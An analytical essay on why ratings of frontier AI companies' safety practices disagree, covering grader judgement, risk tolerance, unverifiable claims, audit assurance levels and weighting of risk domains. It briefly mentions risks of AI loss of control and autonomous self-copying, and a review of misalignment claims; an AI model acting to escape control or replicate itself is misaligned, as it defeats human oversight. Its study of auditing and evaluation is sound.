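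Raters also disagree somewhat over measurement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers use SaferAI's criteria for the Safety Frameworks domain, yet they put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta. Timing may be part of the reason. Berg and colleagues could mostly ignore timing because they compared ratings from the same year, but the institute collected evidence until June 2026, and by then several companies had revised their frameworks.

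The line between scope and measurement is also harder to draw for AI companies. SaferAI gives credit for a promise to let outsiders test a model's safeguards, while the AI Safety Index gives credit for outside testing that has taken place. This is a difference in measurement if "outside testing" is one category, but a difference in scope if promises and practices are separate categories. The ESG study had the same difficulty. Measurement's share of the disagreement rose from 56% to 60% with broader categories, and all of the disagreement would have counted as scope if the study had matched only identical indicators. The 56% therefore depends partly on how the study drew its categories, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for AI.

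### Differences in judgement between graders

Two graders can score the same document differently on the same criterion, as SaferAI's researchers acknowledge. Their scores for internal auditing are an example. Microsoft writes that its framework is subject to its wider corporate procedures, including independent internal audit. G42 commits to independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy. SaferAI gave Microsoft 50% and G42 25%, reasoning that checking compliance is different from checking whether controls work. But the researchers also say it is unclear whether Microsoft's audits go beyond procedural compliance, so another careful grader could have given both companies the same score or put G42 ahead.

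SaferAI's process does not show how often this happens, because one researcher set each initial score and colleagues then reviewed it. Review catches mistakes, but it does not show how far apart two graders would be if they scored independently.

The AI Safety Index has several independent reviewers, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell which differences between companies are larger than the differences between reviewers. As a rough illustration, suppose that four reviewers grade each domain and that their grades have a standard deviation of one full letter, or 1 point. The standard error is then 0.5 points (1/√4) for a domain average, about 0.2 (0.5/√6) for the average of six domains, and about 0.29 for the gap between two companies. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would be smaller than that standard error, while Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over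 Meta would be more than twice as large as it.

This calculation assumes that a reviewer's errors in one domain are unrelated to their errors in another, but the ESG study suggests they are related. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after they accounted for the company and the category. They suspect this happens partly because agencies assign analysts to companies, so an analyst's general opinion of a company influences every score. Some agencies also refuse to give a good score on any question the company has left unanswered.

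Both could happen with AI companies. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index have opinions about Anthropic or xAI before they read the evidence, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A company that really is better will also tend to do well in several domains, so consistent grades alone do not prove bias.

### The missing risk tolerance

Raters who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a company is doing enough, because there is no shared risk tolerance to judge it against. The companies do not supply one either. In SaferAI's study, Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

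The few figures companies give differ widely. xAI sets a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alaga and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic starting at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and call their own threshold somewhat arbitrary. Neither xAI nor OpenAI states what probability of such harm it would accept.

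Without an agreed tolerance, raters must compare companies with something else, and their choice can change the grade. Suppose Larkmoor's safeguards leave a 0.8% chance per year of a $500 million cyberattack, and its typical competitor's leave a 2% chance. A rater who compares Larkmoor with its competitors gives it an A. A rater who compares it with established practice in aviation or nuclear power might give it a C, because it has estimated its risk but has no internal auditors. A rater who thinks society should accept no more than a 0.1% chance fails both companies. If the competitors then cut their risk to 0.4%, Larkmoor loses its A from the first rater even though its own risk is still 0.8%.

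SaferAI's results show how much a rating depends on what a company is compared with. Anthropic's 34% is the highest score among the twelve companies. It is 63% of the "peer ceiling", the score for combining the best existing commitments, but only about a third of what SaferAI would expect by the standards of other high-risk industries. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B- in the domain that uses SaferAI's criteria. The Index's reviewers had a newer version of Anthropic's policy, but the two ratings would look contradictory even if both raters had read the same text.

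An absolute grading scale does not solve this problem by itself. In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, a C means a company's effort is just short of "commensurate with the stakes", and a D means it is not commensurate, but graders have to decide for themselves how much effort the stakes demand. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index also grade against absolute standards, so some of the hidden spread in their grades may come from different views about acceptable risk.

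Some companies already set their own standards relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. If raters also graded companies only against each other, the whole industry could weaken its safeguards together without any company losing its rank.

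Stelling and colleagues also report the case for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This may justify a company in accepting more risk, but its rating should still show the increase. Until there is an agreed risk tolerance, raters could state the tolerance they assume, or show how the grade would change under a stricter and a looser one.

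### Can raters reduce the disagreement?

The simplest remedy for differences in judgement is double grading, in which two people score every criterion without seeing each other's scores. SaferAI would need a second set of 780 scores, though it could start with a random sample. It could also limit the rater effect by assigning graders to criteria instead of companies, so that one person grades internal auditing at all twelve.

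The rater should then publish how well the graders agreed, using a statistic that allows for chance. Many of SaferAI's scores are close to zero, so two graders would often agree just by marking most things as absent. If two graders each check 100 items and each mark five as present, with no overlap, they agree on 90% of the items without agreeing on anything the company does. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; in this example it is about zero.

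Researchers generally want an alpha above 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six ESG agencies reached 0.55. The Future of Life Institute could calculate alpha for each domain of its AI Safety Index and publish the range of grades without naming the reviewers. The sample would be small, since the panel has only seven members. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 graders, but they accept that so many experts will often be hard to find.

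A Delphi study goes further by letting graders discuss anonymous summaries of one another's reasons in a workshop before they grade again. This helps when one grader has missed a passage or misunderstood a criterion. But it takes a lot of time, and Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may defer to the best-known experts rather than follow the best arguments. A rater who uses this method should publish the grades from before and after the discussion, because agreement in the final round could come from either learning or deference.

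These remedies address inconsistent judgement, but they would do little to close the gap between Meta's 21% and 5% ratings, because even perfectly consistent graders would still be grading different things.

Some researchers think such differences are useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it, and discourage research into better ones. They also find that existing scores are informative despite the disagreement. *Aggregate Confusion* accepts that raters may legitimately differ over scope and weight, since users care about different things, but considers disagreement over measurement a problem if ratings are supposed to rest on facts that anyone can check.

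The same distinction makes sense for AI. A regulator who wants to know what Meta has promised can use SaferAI's score, and someone choosing an employer by its safety research can look at AI Lab Watch. Averaging the two scores to get 13% would help neither. When raters measure the same thing, averaging their scores can reduce error, but it helps less if they share evidence. Averaging three equally reliable ratings with independent errors cuts the typical error by about 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only about 18%.

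Several ratings are therefore better than one if readers can see where they overlap. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators require ESG agencies to map their indicators to a common set of categories, but let the agencies choose what to measure and how. AI raters could do this mapping voluntarily, with separate categories for promises and practices.

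## How should a rating treat claims that outsiders cannot check?

Raters mostly take AI companies at their word. The Future of Life Institute writes that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. SaferAI's researchers score each safety framework at face value. A company that overstates its safeguards can gain points from both, and keep them unless a journalist or an employee exposes the exaggeration.

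Outsiders can check some claims by reading a web page, but nobody yet knows how to check others.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check some claims using public documents. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results but did not do so when it released Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds that xAI had included in its draft framework but later dropped. A rater can only notice this if somebody has kept the draft, so raters should archive old versions.

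Outsiders can check other claims by testing the product. If a company says its chatbot refuses harmful requests, anyone with an account can try some. The Future of Life Institute uses results from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which covers a model's robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour.

A good test result may not apply beyond the test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings evaluators try. A tester who examines only the public chatbot may also miss the riskiest version of the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may run special versions for particular customers, and that it can relax a filter or add a tool without changing the underlying model.

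Outsiders cannot check some claims without the company's internal data. In 2026 Anthropic reported in the model card for Haiku 5.5 that its AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's data on training and computing power and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested.

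The company's 1.7 is inside METR's interval, so the two figures do not conflict. But METR did question a more important judgement, whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, though it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low. A rater who relied on Anthropic's report alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

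Evidence from inside a company can still be poor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity differs from the speed of a whole company.

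No method can yet confirm certain claims. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. An auditor could confirm that a company does this monitoring. But the companies and outside evaluators told NPR that evaluation methods are far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. A rater could examine how hard a company had looked for failures, but could not verify a claim that its system would always behave as intended.

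A claim can become easier to check over time. For example, outsiders can test a model's hacking skill once the company releases the model, but by then the company has already decided that the release was safe.

### Why some secrecy is legitimate

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. A detailed public account of how the company guards the weights would help a thief plan the theft. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on this protection, so the Future of Life Institute cannot assess that spending. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

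Companies have reason to keep some information secret. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Companies also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, since publishing them could help an attacker. Privacy law and export controls forbid some disclosures. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because a company that obtains them could train its model on the answers.

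Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that explaining what is speeding up the company's AI R&D would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

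His reason may be sincere, but it also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. Raters could ask every company for a similar list, with a reason for each omission.

A company can keep information from the public and still let an outsider check it. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. An AI company can show an auditor its plan for protecting model weights under the same kind of agreement, and the auditor can publish a conclusion without the details.

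### Four ways to score an unverified claim

Take an invented example in which a rater scores how well companies protect their model weights, on a scale from 0 to 5. Company A claims level 4, but outsiders have verified only level 1. Company B claims level 3, and an auditor has verified it. The rater could score them in at least four ways, where p is the probability that A's claim is true:

| Scoring rule | Company A | Company B | Ranking |
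|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 4 | 3 | A first |
| Verified only | 1 | 3 | B first |
| Expected score | 1 + 3p | 3 | A first if p is above 2/3 |
| Range | 1 to 4 | 3 | None |

Scoring claims at face value rewards companies for making ambitious ones. A company can take first place by editing a document without changing its security. The threat of punishment for false claims would make this approach safer. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that is a small sum for the largest developers.

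If a rating counts only what outsiders have verified, Company A has a strong reason to let an auditor in, because it could gain up to three levels. But this rule also scores Company A as if its unverified protections did not exist, although the rater has no evidence that they are missing. It favours practices that are easy to prove over practices that prevent more harm, and it favours companies that can pay for an audit.

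A's expected score rises with the probability, p, that its claim is true. If the claim is true, A is at level 4, and otherwise the rater assumes it is at level 1. The expected score is therefore 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is greater than B's 3 only if p is greater than two thirds. If a company with a false claim is usually at level 2, the expected score becomes 2 + 2p, and p only has to be greater than one half. The ranking therefore depends on guesses about how often the company exaggerates and by how much.

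This rule can also reward exaggeration. Suppose the rater gives every claim a 60% chance of being true. A scores 2.8 by claiming level 4, but would score 3.4 and overtake B by claiming level 5. To remove the incentive, the rater would have to give the level 5 claim a chance of 45% or less. Because these probabilities would otherwise be just the rater's opinion of the company, an auditor could help by checking a random sample of companies' past claims and publishing how many were true at each level.

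Reporting a range rewards A for providing evidence only if readers care about the width of the range. A reader who looks only at the bottom of A's range is effectively using the verified-only rule, and one who looks only at the top is taking A at its word. Readers can still use the range for some comparisons, since a company verified at level 5 ranks above A and one verified at level 0 ranks below it. The range can also help a regulator decide where to inspect, because a regulator with time for one inspection would learn more by visiting A than B.

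The best rule depends on why nobody has verified the claim. If A could let an auditor check the claim but refuses, counting only level 1 is reasonable, because A can fix the problem. If no auditor knows how to check the claim, the same rule would give every company the minimum and hide real differences between them. In that case, a range would better reflect the uncertainty.

### Should silence count as bad news?

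Sometimes a company makes no claim. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers might assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

To see their reasoning, suppose that five companies are at levels 1 to 5, and that each can either prove its level for free or say nothing. If all five say nothing, a rater can only give each the average, which is 3. The companies at levels 4 and 5 do better by proving their levels. The average of the other three is then 2, so the company at level 3 also does better by proving its level. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the company at level 2 does the same. Only the company at level 1 has no reason to prove its level, so the rater can infer that level from its silence.

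This "unravelling" happens only if companies know their own levels, can prove them without expense or other loss, cannot get away with lying, and all want a higher score. Raters must also know all this and draw the right conclusion from a company's silence.

The assumption that companies can prove their claims often fails for AI companies. If nobody can check a claim, a company at level 1 can claim level 5 as easily as any other company can, so a rater learns little from its claim or its silence.

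Publishing proof can also hurt a company by revealing its secrets. Suppose that publishing the evidence harms each of the five companies as much as losing 1.6 levels would. The company at level 5 still publishes, because a net 3.4 is better than the average of 3 it would get by staying silent. But the company at level 4 would get a net 2.4, which is less than the 2.5 it gets by staying silent with the other three. Four of the five companies therefore stay silent, and a rater who assumes they are all at level 1 underrates the best of them by three levels.

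A company may not know its own level either. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A company that has never run a human uplift trial has no result to disclose. But this only partly excuses the company in a rating of risk management, because managing risk includes finding out what the level is.

Not every company cares much about its safety grade. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they have the four lowest scores in its index. Grossman and Milgrom would predict this pattern, but it is weak evidence for their argument because answering the survey earns credit in the index and gives reviewers more information.

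Raters can still mark a company down for not disclosing something it must know and could easily share. A company knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy or an executive in charge of risk, and saying so reveals no dangerous information. SaferAI gives a score of 0% for anything a framework does not mention, which is reasonable for criteria like these but less so for the technical details of how a company protects its weights.

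Refusing to show those details to an auditor is more telling, because a confidentiality agreement removes much of the harm disclosure could do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors treat the refusal as a reason to think worse of the company (an "adverse inference"). They cite similar practice in financial auditing, and want a fair way to settle disputes over whether a refusal was justified.

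### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and how much that conclusion depends on the company's word. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, so they have some interest in audits becoming common.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one AI system over a few weeks or months. The auditors can query several versions of the system and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. They also get an organisation chart, limited internal information and interviews with key staff. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. It cannot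 detect concealment or differences between what the company documents and what it does. The auditors might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. AAL-1 is feasible now and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

At AAL-2, moderate assurance, auditors spend at least several months at the company and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see internal safety cases, records of decisions and samples of training logs, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They can discover that a company has been careless, selected only favourable results, or ignored its own policy. They could also confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular launch. But they assume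 that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost at $1 million or more, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets.

AAL-3, high assurance, requires the auditors and the company to have a relationship of several years. The auditors have full access to every model and its training data, may interview anyone relevant and examine any decision, and monitor the company continuously. They also track its use of computing power, so they could conclude that it has run no secret training above an agreed size. They no longer rely on the company's statements for anything important, but they rely on their monitoring tools working. They should catch most concealment, though perhaps not a sophisticated conspiracy that compromised the tools. AAL-3 was not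 feasible in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that it might become so in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where auditors must expect the company to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, test hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. They could then verify compliance with a restriction even if the company had tried hard to evade it. Only entirely new ways of cheating, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography, should escape them. Governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-4 is not yet feasible, and was estimated to become so in late 2027 at the earliest. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

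Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Real reviews don't fit neatly into these levels, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review provides AAL-1 assurance at most, and arguably less, because the reviewers tested nothing themselves. METR's eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving was closer to AAL-2, though only on that question.

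In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk evaluation teams have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms still fall short of AAL-3, under which auditors may examine anything. Some other evaluators at Anthropic, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have a narrower task and need the company's approval to publish. A rater who records only that outside experts reviewed the company would miss these differences.

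A reviewer given more access may still have to rely on the company's word. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The answers and interviews are still statements by the company. A document written before anyone planned a review is usually better evidence, because its author had less reason to tailor it for reviewers.

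The public may also be less able to check a review when the reviewers have seen more. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review that relied only on its report, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the eleven-week study. METR's researchers had much better grounds for their conclusions in that study, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more. A rating should therefore record what the auditor saw and how much of it the public can see. It should also mention who appoints and pays the auditor.

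### Should assurance be part of the grade?

A rater can report the level of assurance beside a company's score or use it to adjust the score. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state it explicitly. The main reason to state it separately in a rating too is that assurance differs from safety, since a thorough audit may make the auditors very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

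Combining a company's level of protection and whether it has been verified into one number hides the difference between proven and claimed protection. Suppose a rater cuts the score for any unverified claim by a quarter. Company A's claimed 4 becomes a 3, the same as company B's verified 3, so readers can't tell which company has proved a moderate level of protection and which has only claimed a high one. Company A could also score 3.75, higher than B, by claiming a 5.

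The argument for including assurance in the headline grade is that many people read only that grade. If assurance appears in a separate column that few people read, a company loses little by refusing an audit. The AI Safety Index already includes assurance in its grades to some extent. Three of its six criteria for Risk Assessment cover outside scrutiny: independent review of safety tests, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. If the institute also cut the scores of companies without audits, it would penalise them twice for the same thing. The GovAI rubric keeps assurance separate by giving transparency and external scrutiny their own grades.

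A rater could show the assurance level beside each score and also use it to cap grades. A would appear as "1 to 4, AAL-1" and B as "3, AAL-2", and no company could earn the top grade on a criterion without an AAL-2 audit of it. A could then no longer come out ahead on its claims alone, and the rater would not have to claim to know A's true level. The cap should require only a level of assurance that auditors can currently provide. If it required AAL-3 today, no company could earn the top grade, however good its safeguards were.

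A rating should assign an assurance level to each claim instead of to a whole company. METR studied Anthropic's claims about automated research in depth but reviewed the company's claims about misalignment much more lightly, so a single level for Anthropic would overstate the evidence for the misalignment claims or understate the evidence for the research claims.

Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for example after a company gives its model a new tool. They want each conclusion to expire automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. Raters who publish twice a year cannot keep up with every change, but they can print the date of each audit and the model version the auditors examined.

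## How should different risks be weighted?

Even if auditors verified every claim, a rater would still have to decide how much each one counts. A company may guard its models well against biological misuse but poorly against cyberattacks, so its total score depends on how much weight the rater gives each risk.

### Kinds of risk and kinds of practice

Raters can give weights to kinds of risk, such as biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and everyday harms to users. They can also give weights to kinds of practice, such as testing, governance and disclosure. Suppose a rater scores Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, on two practices for each of four risks:

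| Kind of risk | Testing | Safeguards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Cyberattack | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Everyday harms | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 50 |

If the rater publishes only the bottom row, readers cannot see that Larkmoor has almost no protection against loss of control. Changing the weights of the practices does not reveal this gap. Giving testing three quarters of the weight, for example, raises the total from 50 to 55. But giving loss of control half the weight, and the other three risks a sixth each, lowers the total to 40.

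SaferAI assigns weights to companies' practices, not to kinds of risk such as biology or hacking. On its July 2025 score sheet, which the Future of Life Institute published, risk identification makes up 25% of the total. The handling of known risks makes up 40% of that domain, and half of that 40% is for covering the risks described in the research literature. Breadth of coverage is therefore worth 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Kinds of risk also affect some other criteria. For example, a company loses points if it sets a tolerance for only some of its risks.

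An overall score built this way can hide a large gap in how a company handles a particular risk. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that companies' protections against loss of control were far less developed than the rest, and that companies mostly described research directions instead of safeguards. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

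The AI Safety Index is a partial exception, because two of its six domains, Current Harms and Existential Safety, concern kinds of harm.

Companies set weights too, because leaving a risk out of a safety framework gives it a weight of zero. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study monitor two to four kinds of risk. OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, such as whether the harm would be severe and measurable, but they don't explain how the excluded risks fail those tests. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it says research into the likelihood of these risks is immature. That is a good reason to be uncertain about them, but by leaving them out, Cohere treats them as if it knew they were negligible.

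### What equal weights assume

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both weight their domains equally. This assumes that ten points in one domain are worth as much as ten points in another, so the choice is less neutral than it looks.

Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the rater divides up the subject. SaferAI left internal governance out of its first ratings in 2024, reasoning that governance influences everything else a company does, so a separate score might count the same strength twice. It later added governance as a fourth domain. Under equal weights, adding a fourth domain cuts each of the other three from a third of the total to a quarter.

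The weight of governance decides who comes first in SaferAI's later study. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, and it owes this lead to governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. Across the other three domains Anthropic averages 29.3% and OpenAI 32.7%. If governance has weight g and the other domains share the rest equally, the totals are:

- Anthropic: 49g + 29.3(1 − g)
- OpenAI: 35g + 32.7(1 − g)

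OpenAI and Anthropic score the same when governance counts for about 19%. Below that, OpenAI leads, for example by 33% to 31% when governance counts for 10%. When governance counts for 40%, Anthropic leads by 37% to 34%.

SaferAI's original worry about double counting supports a low weight for governance, while Stelling and colleagues support a high one by arguing that strong governance can stop competitive pressure from gradually weakening everything else. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data cannot show which weight is right. If every combination of the four weights were equally likely, Anthropic would lead in about 57% of cases.

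Other comparisons depend little or not at all on the weights. OpenAI scored higher than Meta and Google DeepMind in all four domains, so it ranks above both under any weighting. Meta scored higher than Anthropic only in risk analysis and evaluation. If the other three domains had equal weights, Meta would overtake Anthropic only if risk analysis and evaluation made up more than about 76% of the total. A rater could publish this kind of check with every ranking, so that readers know which differences depend on the choice of weights.

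Even with equal weights, domains whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. A domain in which every company scored 20% would have no effect on the order, whatever its weight. In SaferAI's study, governance scores run from 7% to 49%, while scores for analysis and evaluation run only from 5% to 28%, so governance does more to separate the companies.

There is still a decent case for equal weights when nobody has evidence for better ones. They are easy to understand, and they make it harder for a rater to pick the winner by adjusting weights after seeing the scores. Whatever weights a rater prefers, it should fix them before grading starts.

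### Averages, geometric means and floors

The formula that combines the domain scores determines whether a strong domain can make up for a weak one.

In an ordinary average, a high score in one area can fully offset a low score in another. Larkmoor scores 80 for governance and 20 for treatment, so it averages 50, the same as a rival that scores 50 for both.

With a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, high scores offset low ones less. Larkmoor gets √(80 × 20) = 40, while its rival still gets 50. A company also gains more from improving its weakest area. Ten more points for treatment would raise Larkmoor's geometric mean to about 49, while ten more for governance would raise it only to about 42.

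If a company's rating is its lowest score, high scores can't make up for a low one, so Larkmoor gets 20. With floors, the rater instead sets minimum scores for only a few criteria. For example, the rater might rule that no company scoring below 30 for treatment can get better than a D. Companies that meet every minimum get an ordinary average of their scores.

The choice greatly affects the AI Safety Index. The next table compares the published averages with two alternatives. The geometric means use the numeric equivalent of each domain's letter grade, because the Future of Life Institute publishes domain results only as letters.

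| Company | Published average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0 | F |

If companies are rated by their lowest domain grade, Anthropic no longer leads OpenAI, and six of the nine companies fail. Meta, with an F in one domain, gets the same result as Mistral, with an F in five. The zeros in the geometric column are also somewhat too harsh, because an F can stand for any domain average below 0.7.

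Existential Safety is the lowest-graded domain, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies. The lowest-grade rule therefore amounts to ignoring the other five domains. Readers who think existential safety matters more than anything else may accept that, but they should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of the formula.

Whether strength in one area should offset failure in another depends on how the two are connected. To prevent a disaster, a company may have to succeed at three steps: noticing a dangerous ability, deciding to act on it, and having safeguards that work. Suppose company A succeeds at these steps with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20%, and company B succeeds at each with a probability of 60%. Averaging would rank A higher (67% against 60%), but if the steps are independent, B is more likely to succeed at all three (22% against 16%).

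Other practices back each other up. If one filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a second, independent filter misses 50%, only 5% get past both. The strong filter makes up for the weak one, so a minimum standard for each filter would force the company to spend money improving the weak one when that money would be better spent elsewhere.

Failing to control one kind of risk doesn't undo a company's protection against others, but that protection doesn't prevent the harm from the failure either. Good protection against bioweapons does nothing for a hospital whose records hackers have encrypted. If the aim is to reduce total harm, a company can fairly offset a little more of one harm with much less of another, but if the aim is to keep everyone's risk below some limit, each kind of risk needs its own minimum standard of protection. The choice between these aims is ethical, so better measurement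 will not settle disagreements about it.

Floors also magnify grading errors. On SaferAI's scale, a floor at 50% could make a company's whole grade depend on whether one grader thinks a passage addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately". Extending the idea to every criterion with a geometric mean would be worse. Seven of the twelve companies SaferAI rated scored 0% for internal audit, so at least those seven would get a zero overall if all 65 criteria were included. Floors make most sense for a few criteria where the evidence is clear and failure would defeat a company's other precautions, such as whether it tests a model for dangerous abilities before using it.

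### Weighting by expected loss

One way to weight kinds of risk is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Here are invented figures for the harm that Larkmoor's models might cause in a year:

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against ordinary users | 100% | $40 million | $40 million | 28% |
| Large cyberattack | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | 3% |
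| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | 69% |

The pandemic gets more than two thirds of the weight even though it will almost certainly not happen that year. If its probability is 1 in 100,000, its weight falls to 18% and fraud gets 73%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the pandemic gets 96%. A rater cannot tell from experience which probability is right, because a hundred years without a pandemic would be likely under all three. The weights for the whole rating therefore depend on the pandemic's probability, which is the number the rater knows least about.

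The weight given to each risk should also depend on how much of the loss a company could prevent. If good practice could stop 75% of the fraud but only 10% of the pandemic risk, the preventable losses would be $30 million and $10 million, so fraud would get more weight.

Expected loss also treats a guaranteed loss of $100 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad. A company can pay for the guaranteed loss, but nobody could make up for the trillion-dollar disaster, and human extinction has no obvious price. Someone who thinks society should be especially cautious about irreversible harm will give such harm more weight than its expected loss.

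Rating scales often make the opposite mistake and give catastrophes too little weight. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains a chart that scores harms from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm, for an expected severity of 2.55. A catastrophe counts only five times as much as a negligible harm on that scale, so it contributes 10% of the result. If each step stood for ten times as much harm as the one before, the catastrophe would contribute 73%. The chart partly compensates by also showing the chance of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% in the example.

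The chart comes from the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks, a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks (Noetel 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The experts came from universities, large companies, government AI safety institutes and elsewhere, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They considered 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, as MIT Sloan describes. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, and under "pragmatic mitigation" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

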